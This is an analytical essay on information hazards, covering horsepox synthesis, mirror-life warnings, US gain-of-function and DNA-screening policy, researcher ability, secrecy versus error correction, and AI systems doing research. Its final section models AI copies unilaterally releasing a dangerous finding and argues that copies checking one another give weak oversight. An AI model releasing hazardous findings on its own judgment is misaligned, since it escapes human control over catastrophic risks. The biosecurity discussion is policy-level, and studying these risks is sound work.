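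Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on facts the dispute left largely unresolved. Publishing the changes helps defenders only if laboratories examine enough samples to spot them and governments can respond in time. The only attackers it helps are those who can already do advanced virology but could not have made the discovery themselves. The US government later began vetting proposals for such research before funding them, so that officials could consider the danger before anyone created the data.

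### Horsepox

In November 2016 the virologist David Evans told a World Health Organization committee that his team in Canada had synthesised the extinct horsepox virus. Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before doctors eradicated it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), the company Tonix issued a press release in March 2017, and two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. The achievement had therefore been public for most of a year before the paper added the method.

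Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) argued that the techniques used to synthesize horsepox applied directly to smallpox and that the research crossed a "red line". Inglesby's *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* (2018) also objected that publishing the synthesis process lowered the technical hurdles.

According to Berger (2024), the researchers who synthesized horsepox virus wanted to prove it could be done and to develop a virus that could attack cancer. They also hoped for a smallpox vaccine with fewer side effects. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz considered the scientific basis for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker. Noyce and Evans replied to their critics in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that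 the work shows synthetic biology can probably produce any virus. Evans told Kushner in *A Pox on Us All* that "nothing will stop the state actor or technically sophisticated country" that wants to do this.

That is a reasonable argument about states, but publication helps them least because they can do the work anyway. The critics were more concerned about laboratories that could follow a published method but not develop one. *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* supports Evans in part, since it describes the experiment as demonstrating abilities that scientists already assumed existed. If so, the idea was not rare, but a tested method could still have been.

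Gregory Lewis asks whether the synthesis of horsepox was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred pursues work that the others would avoid. Journals can produce the same effect. If each journal has a one-in-three chance of accepting a paper, an author who tries three has a 70% chance of publishing it, even though most journals would reject it.

The facts fit this reading fairly well, but not completely. Evans consulted an international committee before he published, although only after he had finished the synthesis. The curse also applies only if other capable scientists considered the same project and decided against it because of the danger. Some may have found it uninteresting or too expensive.

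In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020) that nobody seemed to notice. The lack of publicity presumably attracted fewer attackers, but it also meant nobody pressed the company or regulators to explain why the work was worth doing.

### The warning about mirror life

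Scientists worried about mirror life decided to draw attention to it early. Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses, and nobody has created any. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating such organisms, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the natural defences of people, animals and plants. They also published a long technical report, recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria, and asked funders not to support attempts.

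The information was potent, but the general idea was not very rare, since laboratories had been pursuing mirror life openly. Their researchers meant well and would probably have continued without a warning. This danger closely matches Bostrom's type-0 vulnerability, in which the first people to use a technology cause a disaster by accident. Funders could act on the warning at once, but attackers could not act on it quickly, because the scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade and a great deal of money.

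These conditions are unusual. If mirror bacteria had been easy to make, the warning would have given attackers a goal they could reach before governments responded. The scientists also accepted a lasting attention hazard, since the report will still be available if the bacteria ever become easy to make.

Other scientists discussed the danger at a conference in Paris in June 2025. In July 2026 the US government listed the creation of mirror organisms in a footnote among the kinds of dangerous research it will not fund. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson called this "excellent" and in line with what many signatories of the *Science* article had wanted. This is a quick result for a warning about organisms that do not exist, although the footnote binds only recipients of US federal money.

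### US rules on dangerous research

In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) permanently replaced it. The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which covers experiments that are likely to make a biological agent more harmful in any of several ways and whose results could have serious consequences for society. Researchers whose work only might have such results can still get funding if a new independent body reviews the proposal and finds that it falls outside the prohibition.

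The policy replaces rules that applied mainly to listed pathogens and experiments. Lewis and colleagues had criticised such lists because scientists could easily produce hazardous information through work the lists didn't cover. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the new test can apply to any biological agent and depends on what the research might lead to. The definition of serious consequences explicitly mentions information hazards, so officials could now object to an experiment on a harmless virus if its results would help someone misuse a deadly one.

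Wain-Hobson reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, which received American government funding. It also prohibits funding for recreating extinct agents such as horsepox, but it would not have stopped Evans, because a private company funded his work in Canada. According to the policy, ending all such research in the United States will require further legislation. In November, Jones Day (2026) still described private funding as a matter for a working group to explore.

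Most of the new duties apply before or during an experiment. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposed work is dangerous. If an approved project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such a change may lose federal funding for up to five years. This penalty could discourage concealment, but it could also discourage scientists from looking closely at a surprising result.

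The policy is much weaker on publication. It recommends that journals consider special reviews for potentially dangerous work, but does not require them. In effect, the government is trying to reduce the number of people searching in dangerous areas because it has little control over who releases what they find.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work, even work that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of foreign concerns. If scientists propose to make such an agent in a laboratory, the usual rules apply. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials chose to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of banning funding for it. The exemption leaves a gap in a policy that recognises information hazards, because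 a design is itself information.

Microbiologists have objected that the policy could weaken the country's defences. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's strategy chief, who would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. The policy allows the development of essential medical products, but scientists do not always know in advance which experiments will contribute to them.

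One passage of the policy gives federal agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. NIH (2026), the main federal funder of medical research, has drafted a separate biosafety policy that would extend its rules on genetic engineering to all biohazards. Public comments on the draft closed on 19 October.

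### Controlling materials and access to data

Once a method is public, governments can still make the materials harder to obtain. A US policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it from approved suppliers, according to a *Science* report summarised in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The suppliers must verify customers' identities and check orders for dangerous sequences, which they previously did voluntarily. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* gives the deadlines for NIH-funded researchers as 13 July 2027 for DNA and 11 October 2027 for machines.

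NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends that Congress extend the policy to other buyers. An attacker is unlikely to be working on a federal grant, so the policy will improve security most if suppliers decide to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall, one of the experts 王 cites, supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in natural pandemics.

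Screening also creates a new secret to protect, because attackers would like to know which suppliers are careless. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal of "strategic ambiguity" for 2030, meaning that public information would leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. They also want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous orders in realistic tests. The two goals conflict to some extent, since publishing each supplier's results would push the worst to improve but would also show attackers which suppliers to try.

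Lewis and colleagues suggest verifying who gets access to hazardous data, as a compromise between publishing it and withholding it. Suppose 495 defenders and 5 attackers apply, and reviewers have a 5% chance of rejecting each defender and a 90% chance of rejecting each attacker. About 470 defenders get the data, but there is a 41% chance that at least one attacker does too. If reviewers had a 99% chance of rejecting each attacker, that risk would fall to 5%. Tiered access can therefore preserve most of the benefit to defenders, but even a small error rate is dangerous when a single attacker could cause a catastrophe.

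The tiered scheme at IBBIS covers the material from one study. National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* describes two bills in Congress from September 2026. One would have the federal cybersecurity agency oversee the protection of systems that hold genetic data. This would make theft harder, but scientists and funders would still have to decide which data are too dangerous to publish and who may see them.

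## Whether a few very able researchers are more dangerous than many ordinary ones

The discovery model treats all searchers as equally able, so only their number matters. But one exceptional physicist may be more likely to find a particular hazard than a thousand average ones. A small group of very able researchers could be especially dangerous for two independent reasons. First, they may be the only people able to find certain hazards. Second, when a few people do all the research on a subject, they are also the ones who check it and decide what to do with it, which would matter even if they were no cleverer than anyone else.

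### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose making a discovery requires ability at least four standard deviations above average, and ability is normally distributed. About 32 people in a million would qualify. If everyone's ability rose by one standard deviation, perhaps because of better education or tools, about 1,350 in a million would qualify, roughly 43 times as many. Without that rise in ability, it would take a population of about 43 million to include as many qualified people.

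| Ability needed, in standard deviations above the old average | People per million who qualify | After everyone gains one standard deviation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 841,000 | 1.7-fold |
| 2 | 22,750 | 158,700 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 1,350 | 22,750 | 17-fold |
| 4 | 32 | 1,350 | 43-fold |
| 5 | 0.3 | 32 | 110-fold |

A general rise in ability therefore matters most for the hardest findings. If each qualified person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the finding each year, a group of 32 will take about 32 years on average, and a group of 1,350 will take about nine months.

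Suppose only 32 of a million people are able enough to make a dangerous finding. If a government could identify the most able thousand and put them in one laboratory, it would have all 32, and the laboratory would make the finding as quickly as the whole million. If anyone could make the finding, the same thousand people would have only a thousandth of the million's discovery rate. Whether a small elite group is as dangerous as a large ordinary one therefore depends on how hard the hazard is to find.

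These figures also depend on the threshold being sharp. If each extra standard deviation of ability instead made a person ten times as likely to make the finding, raising everyone by one standard deviation would multiply the discovery rate by ten, the same as having ten times as many people. The most able 1% would still make about half the discoveries. Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth for any dangerous finding, and there are too few people at the far end of the curve to check its shape.

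### Search guided by understanding

The best reason to expect a threshold in ability is Nielsen's point that understanding can lead researchers to discoveries they would never make by chance. He notes that the atomic bomb seemed absurd to anyone who did not know a great deal about relativity, particle physics and branching processes.

Suppose there are a trillion possible configurations of some material, and one of them is dangerous. A thousand people who each test a thousand configurations a year would need a million years to try them all. A researcher who learns enough to rule out half the possibilities shortens the search as much as doubling the number of searchers would. Thirty such insights would leave fewer than a thousand configurations, which one person could test in a year.

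But once someone publishes those insights, less able people can use them. In his story of the easy bomb, Bostrom expects that the secret will soon "no longer take genius" and that any inventive science student could work it out. Nielsen describes a somewhat similar real case. Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a crude bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked through such a design himself. Zimmerman was also an expert, but he had the advantage of knowing that a simple design existed. The material for the bomb remained very hard to obtain.

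The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a joke version of Moore's law, the prediction that computer chips would keep improving at a steady pace. In his version, quoted in Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so at that pace the threshold would fall by one standard deviation every 22.5 years. Lowering the threshold has the same effect as raising everyone's ability by the same amount.

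If the threshold started at an IQ of 160, about 260,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people would qualify. The number would rise to 11 million after 22.5 years and to nearly 190 million after another 22.5. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there is a 23% chance that the initial 260,000 include at least one member, while the 11 million would include about eleven.

Yudkowsky's remark is not a measurement, and Hanson found no rising trend in the damage that individuals can do, which counts against the remark as a description of the past. Yudkowsky also considers only intelligence, but destroying the world would probably take money, materials and practical skill as well.

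Very able scientists may also find dangerous problems unusually attractive. Nielsen admits he is tempted to prove that catastrophes can be easy to cause, because the puzzle interests him, but he thinks scientists should resist the temptation. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who felt the "glitter" of nuclear weapons and blamed many of the world's troubles on the "technical arrogance" people feel when they see what their minds can do.

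### Whether science depends on its stars

If only a few people could make the important findings in a field, the field should slow down when one of them dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests this with 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They had worked in 3,076 narrow subfields, which the paper compares with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

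After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, but scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

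When a star researcher dies, close collaborators seem to lose something they cannot replace. Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 such deaths, all unexpected, and found that collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover.

The results are fairly good evidence that a field in the life sciences can do without any one of its leaders, but weaker evidence about specific discoveries. The 2019 study excludes the star's own papers, so the total leaves out what the star would have written. It also counts papers rather than tracking whether anyone made the star's next finding, and newcomers who took the field in a different direction may never have made it. The stars came from a pool of about 5% of the scientists in their profession, a much larger share than the 32 in a million in the example. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against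 applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or very large ones, such as particle physics.

Multiple discovery also suggests that few individuals are indispensable, but the people who make the same finding may all be exceptional. Fermi and Joliot, whose groups independently found that fission releases neutrons, had both already won Nobel Prizes. If 32 people can make a finding, losing one of them lowers the discovery rate by only 3%, but nobody outside the group could replace them. Stopping such a hazard by persuasion would mean reaching nearly all 32, which is easier than reaching a million people only if someone knows who they are.

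### Small and large teams

In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects to see whether new directions in science come from small groups or large ones. They scored a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without citing its sources, and as developmental if later papers cited both. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when they compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for differences in subject, so differences between people who work alone and people who work in teams only partly explain it.

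Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute the result mainly to how the score works. Larger teams cite more sources, and the more sources a paper cites, the more likely a later paper that cites it is to cite one of those sources as well. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted sources from the larger teams' papers until they cited as few as solo authors' papers, disruption rose with team size. It also rose under a new measure, which compares a paper with one source at a time and averages the scores.

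Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new measure gives obscure sources as much weight as important ones. One of their examples is a 1995 experiment that extended a new state of matter from rubidium to sodium atoms and later earned a share of a Nobel Prize. The old measure gives the paper −0.55 (developmental), but the new one gives it +0.61 (disruptive). Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the old measure classed as developmental, the new one classed 106 as disruptive. Among papers with the same number of sources, teams were still more likely than solo authors to produce strongly developmental work. That alone does not show that they were less likely to produce disruptive work, since teams could produce more of both.

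Earlier studies also disagree. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, found that small teams kept their advantage after adjustments for the number of sources, and that this advantage can take a decade or more to appear. But Huang and Xie found the opposite pattern even when they counted thirty years of citations, so the delay alone cannot explain the disagreement. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) reports that disruption rises with team size after adjustments, but by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of two and teams of twenty-five, which is little more than noise. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes the debate as "not yet settled", and it remains unsettled after the two papers from 2026.

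This research is a poor basis for claiming that small groups are more likely to find hazards. It scores papers on how disruptive they are, but a disruptive paper may be harmless and one that develops an existing idea may be dangerous. The scores also describe individual papers, while the danger depends on everything a given number of researchers produce. If five people working alone write five papers in the time a team of five writes one, the team's paper would have to be five times as likely as each of theirs to contain a hazard for the danger to be equal.

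Team size has a clearer effect on secrecy, because every author knows the finding and could release it. Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that someone releases a finding with a V* of −1 is 29% with two people and about 65% with six. If major discoveries increasingly come from larger teams, they will become harder to keep secret even if their number stays the same.

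### Knowing a hazard and being able to use it

An able person who finds or reads about a hazard may still be unable to turn it into a weapon. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. The usual example is the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Peter Bergen writes in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that the sect had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and recruited from among Japan's best and brightest. Its nerve gas attack on the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives a total of 20 dead and thousands ill for this attack and one in Matsumoto the year before.

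Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the sect, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The sect's leading biologist lacked the right practical experience because he had trained on viruses. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) describes the sect's difficulties using accounts from important insiders. Danzig thought that tacit knowledge mattered less in chemistry, where a properly trained person can follow instructions, so the need for it would offer less protection there.

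If a hazard takes practical skill to use, far fewer people may be able to use it. Suppose 260,000 people in the world are able enough to understand a hazard, and one person in a thousand has the practical skill to use it. If understanding and skill are unrelated, only about 260 people have both. But they are probably related, because people who understand a field often work in it. A group can also combine a person who understands the hazard with another who has the skill, as Aum tried to do.

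The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001 illustrate this second problem. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the US government, was solely responsible. By the FBI's account, one specialist with the right skills and access to a secure laboratory did what a rich organisation could not. The need for tacit knowledge hinders outsiders, however clever, much more than the few experts who already have it.

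Even so, the letters killed five people. Bergen compares this with the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, where a man with no training from a terrorist group killed 49. So far, greater scientific ability has not meant more deaths in terrorist attacks. Education does not seem to keep people out of terrorism either. Bergen cites a study of 335 terrorists in which engineering was by far the most common subject among those who had attended university. The finding does not measure the share of engineers who become terrorists, which is surely tiny.

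These inferences rest on very few cases. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts Aum's programme and the 2001 letters as the only two known attempts of their kind by non-state actors. He also concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade Aum. A group that keeps trying may eventually acquire the skill it lacks, so Aum's failures are better evidence that such weapons were hard to make in the 1990s than that they will remain so.

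### Who checks the calculation

Restricting a line of research to a few people limits leaks, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice a mistake. Scientists on the American nuclear weapons programme made two important predictions in secret, and one of them was wrong.

In 1942, Edward Teller thought that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a reaction that spread through the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered further calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, confirmed that the small, secret group working on the problem had reached the right answer.

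The other prediction concerned Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954. Scientists calculated that it would release the energy of 6 megatons of TNT, with a likely range of 4 to 8, but it released 15. They had assumed that only one of two isotopes in the fuel would contribute to the explosion, but the other contributed even more. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom says it was lucky that the scientists got this calculation wrong and not the one about the atmosphere, since a similar oversight there could have ended human history in 1945.

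Small risks of this kind depend heavily on how well they are checked. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is badly flawed and the chance of disaster is actually 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. A second check that would catch half of such flaws would halve the risk, while making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

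The next table illustrates the conflict between secrecy and correction. It uses the highest of Grimes's estimates of how often people leak secrets and an invented 5% chance that each person with full access notices a given mistake before it does harm.

| People with full access | Chance of a leak within ten years | Chance that nobody notices the mistake | The same chance if half of all mistakes rest on an assumption that everyone shares |
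|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 77% | 89% |
| 50 | 12% | 8% | 54% |
| 500 | 71% | practically zero | 50% |

Going from five people to fifty adds about ten percentage points to the risk of a leak and greatly improves the chance of catching a mistake. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the danger. With a type-0 vulnerability, the danger is an accident and the main threat is an unnoticed mistake, so more people should check the work. For something like the easy bomb, a leak would be far worse than an unnoticed mistake.

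The last column is a reason not to expect too much from adding researchers, since people who share an assumption do not help each other question it. Open publication does not guarantee prompt correction either. Physicists took about a year to notice the oversight in the French chain-reaction equations. Nobody knows whether outside scientists would have caught the Castle Bravo error, but secrecy kept them from trying. It also kept the islanders who suffered from the fallout from questioning the test, because they did not know about it.

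Even where nothing is secret, a field's leading researchers can also discourage others from correcting their mistakes. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders entered a field in larger numbers after a star scientist died. Outsiders seem to have stayed away before then because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. There was little sign that stars had used their influence over money or journals to keep them out, though fewer outsiders entered where the star's close collaborators could still limit access to funding or publication. When a few exceptional people lead a field, their mistakes may therefore go uncorrected for longer than mistakes in a field of ordinary researchers.

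A group that means harm may be less dangerous if it is poor at correcting its mistakes. Aum's leaders ran its weapons programmes themselves and, according to CNAS, often exaggerated their progress to please the sect's founder, Shoko Asahara. The sect also suspended the programmes several times for fear of the police, although the police were remarkably lax. Policing helps even when it catches nobody, because attackers who have to hide cannot ask outside experts what they are doing wrong.

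A well-intentioned laboratory can avoid part of the conflict between checking its work and keeping it secret by letting additional reviewers see only some of the work. In 1942, outside physicists could have examined whether the air would burn without learning how to build the atomic bomb. But they would have learned from the question alone that somebody expected to produce temperatures never before seen on Earth.

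## Whether AI researchers change the risk

AI researchers, meaning AI systems that do research, could simultaneously change how many people or systems search for dangerous knowledge, hold it, use it and decide whether to release it. A company can run thousands of copies of a model and replace it with a more capable one within months. Its customers may use the same model to make the same findings, and people without training can ask it for expert help. The power to release a finding may belong to one company, to millions of customers, or to anyone who downloads the model if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that determine how it works).

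### How much AI adds to the search

By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If an agent accomplished as much in a day as a person, the total effort would be about four times that of the people alone. The discovery rate would also rise about fourfold if no work were duplicated, or roughly double if duplication made the rate grow only with the square root of the number of searchers. Both figures are probably too high, because people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People also still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

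Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. It also put the number of agents at about 30,000. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had earlier reviewed a different Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because it relied on a survey with too small a sample and too few distinctions between answers. Companies' figures are therefore better evidence that AI's share of the research is growing than of the size of that growth. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it.

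AI agents seem to do best when a computer can score their work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents working in parallel closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents open-ended questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that AI adds less to a search when nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like.

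Mathematics offers the clearest evidence about discoveries themselves. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company started training a model on 28 August 2026 and that by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group of results answered one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

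The number of problems attempted is valuable information. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in the summer, Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Without that number, nobody could tell whether the model was reliable or had just made many attempts.

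Some of the results were wrong or less original than they seemed. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the October release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting summer results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI said that a single agent had produced nearly every October paper from a single prompt. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises people to treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model.

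Researchers say it could take years to check everything, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*. AI has evidently sped up the search more than the checking. Computers can help check a proof if someone translates it into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, but the translation may not match the original. A team led by Anders Hansen found such a mismatch between the Lean and written versions of OpenAI's best-known proof, about the equations of fluid flow.

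Biological findings take longer to check than findings in software and cryptography, because somebody has to do an experiment instead of running a test on a computer. AI may therefore bring forward hazards in software and cryptography more than hazards in biology. Fast testing also helps defenders, who can check software patches on a computer.

### Whether a thousand copies count as a thousand searchers

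The discovery model assumes that searchers succeed or fail independently. But copies of one AI model have the same training, so they may succeed and fail at the same things. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives some evidence of this. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean and it passed an automatic check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

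Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved three more problems in only some attempts. On the remaining problems, it failed in all 172 attempts.

Astra succeeded in 14 of about 190 attempts, or 7%, and its successes were concentrated on five problems. If every attempt had had an independent 7% chance of success, it would have solved about 13 different problems. The exercise cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

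Human mathematicians would also solve the easier problems more often, so some of this concentration comes from differences in difficulty rather than from copying. But a second mathematician may know a technique that the first does not, while a second copy of Astra knows the same things as the first. Epoch AI made too few attempts to measure how quickly returns diminish, and it varied the setup between them.

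A more able model solved problems that repeated attempts had failed to solve. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The comparison is not quite fair, since OpenAI did not have to work within Epoch's budget, but it fits the idea that a hard finding needs a searcher above some threshold of ability. If a model isn't able to find a hazard, running ten times as many copies may hardly raise the chance of finding it. The danger could then rise suddenly when a company trains the next model.

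Copies of an AI researcher add most when each works on a different problem, as OpenAI's did with its 4,000 problems. A company that assigns problems this way can avoid much of the duplication that slows independent scientists, but it also decides which problems thousands of searchers work on.

### Rivals, rumours and rediscovery

On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs of the same kind of result. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) call the subject a mathematical cousin of "P versus NP", which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Many computer scientists had thought the result well out of reach.

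Publishing on the same day does not prove that the two companies worked independently. One may have heard about the other's proof and hurried to finish its own. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that even a rumour about someone's work on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas.

AI systems that can do research make it more dangerous to share an idea or draw attention to one. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that other models reached some of OpenAI's ten summer results after the company announced them. If a model can work out the details for anyone who asks the right question, the question may be nearly as dangerous as the answer. Withholding data then protects much less than it did in 1940, when a foreign physicist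 who guessed what the Americans were doing still had to repeat their measurements.

Suppose a million customers use a model that could make a dangerous finding, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of asking it the necessary question. About ten customers will get the finding from it each year. If a news report with no technical details raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, the number rises to about a thousand. The company could prevent this by making the model refuse the question, but it would have to recognise the danger first.

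Withholding one company's result also delays its rediscovery less when rivals have similar models. The competing proofs suggest that this delay could be very short for famous problems, which every company has reason to attempt. It may be longer for obscure hazards, but probably shorter than it was among human scientists, because a company that runs thousands of agents can try problems that no person would have spent a year on.

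### Whether AI gives more people the means to do harm

Expert help could give more people the means to cause a catastrophe even if nobody discovers anything new. In the earlier example, increasing the number of such people from 100,000 to a million raised the chance that at least one belonged to the apocalyptic residual from 9.5% to 63%.

In a randomized trial with 153 participants, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical biology. Four of the participants who could use AI models from mid-2025 (5.2%) completed a set of laboratory tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%). The result is evidence against a very large effect, but the trial was too small to detect a moderate one. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13%, a trial of this size would have produced a statistically significant difference less than a third of the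 time. Newer models may also help more.

The result fits the earlier evidence that practical skill is hard to learn from text. But it applies to beginners, and AI may be more useful to people who have laboratory skills but lack specific knowledge. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers with ample resources, but did not think it had crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and unlike the trial, its assessment did not compare attackers with and without AI, which would be unethical.

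The two findings are consistent, because a model that gives little help to a thousand beginners could still give one skilled group the advice it needs. In the example based on Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, twenty skilled groups together gained as much from a publication as a thousand individuals with little training. A trial with beginners is therefore weak evidence about half of the danger in that example.

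### Who decides whether to release a finding

If any copy of a model can publish a finding on its own, the effect of running more copies depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Take a finding with a V* of −1, which one copy would publish 16% of the time. If all copies share one error, they all make the same decision, so the chance stays at 16% however many there are. If their errors are independent, publication is nearly certain with a few dozen copies. The table also covers two cases in between.

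| Copies able to publish | All errors shared | 90% of the variance shared | 50% of the variance shared | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 20 | 16% | 34% | 65% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 51% | 96% | practically certain |
| 1 million | 16% | 71% | over 99.9% | practically certain |

Real copies probably belong in the middle columns. They have the same training, but they read different documents and receive different instructions, and their outputs are partly random. Astra, for example, solved three of the Erdős problems on some attempts but not on others. Even a small independent part of the error matters when there are many copies. With a thousand copies that share 90% of the variance, the independent 10% raises the chance of a harmful release from 16% to 51%.

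A majority vote also doesn't help when every copy of a model makes the same errors. Five copies that vote will publish the harmful finding 16% of the time, the same as one copy, because they all vote the same way. Asking copies of a model to check one another's decisions may therefore give a company false confidence. Models from different developers would be better checks, unless their training had given them the same errors.

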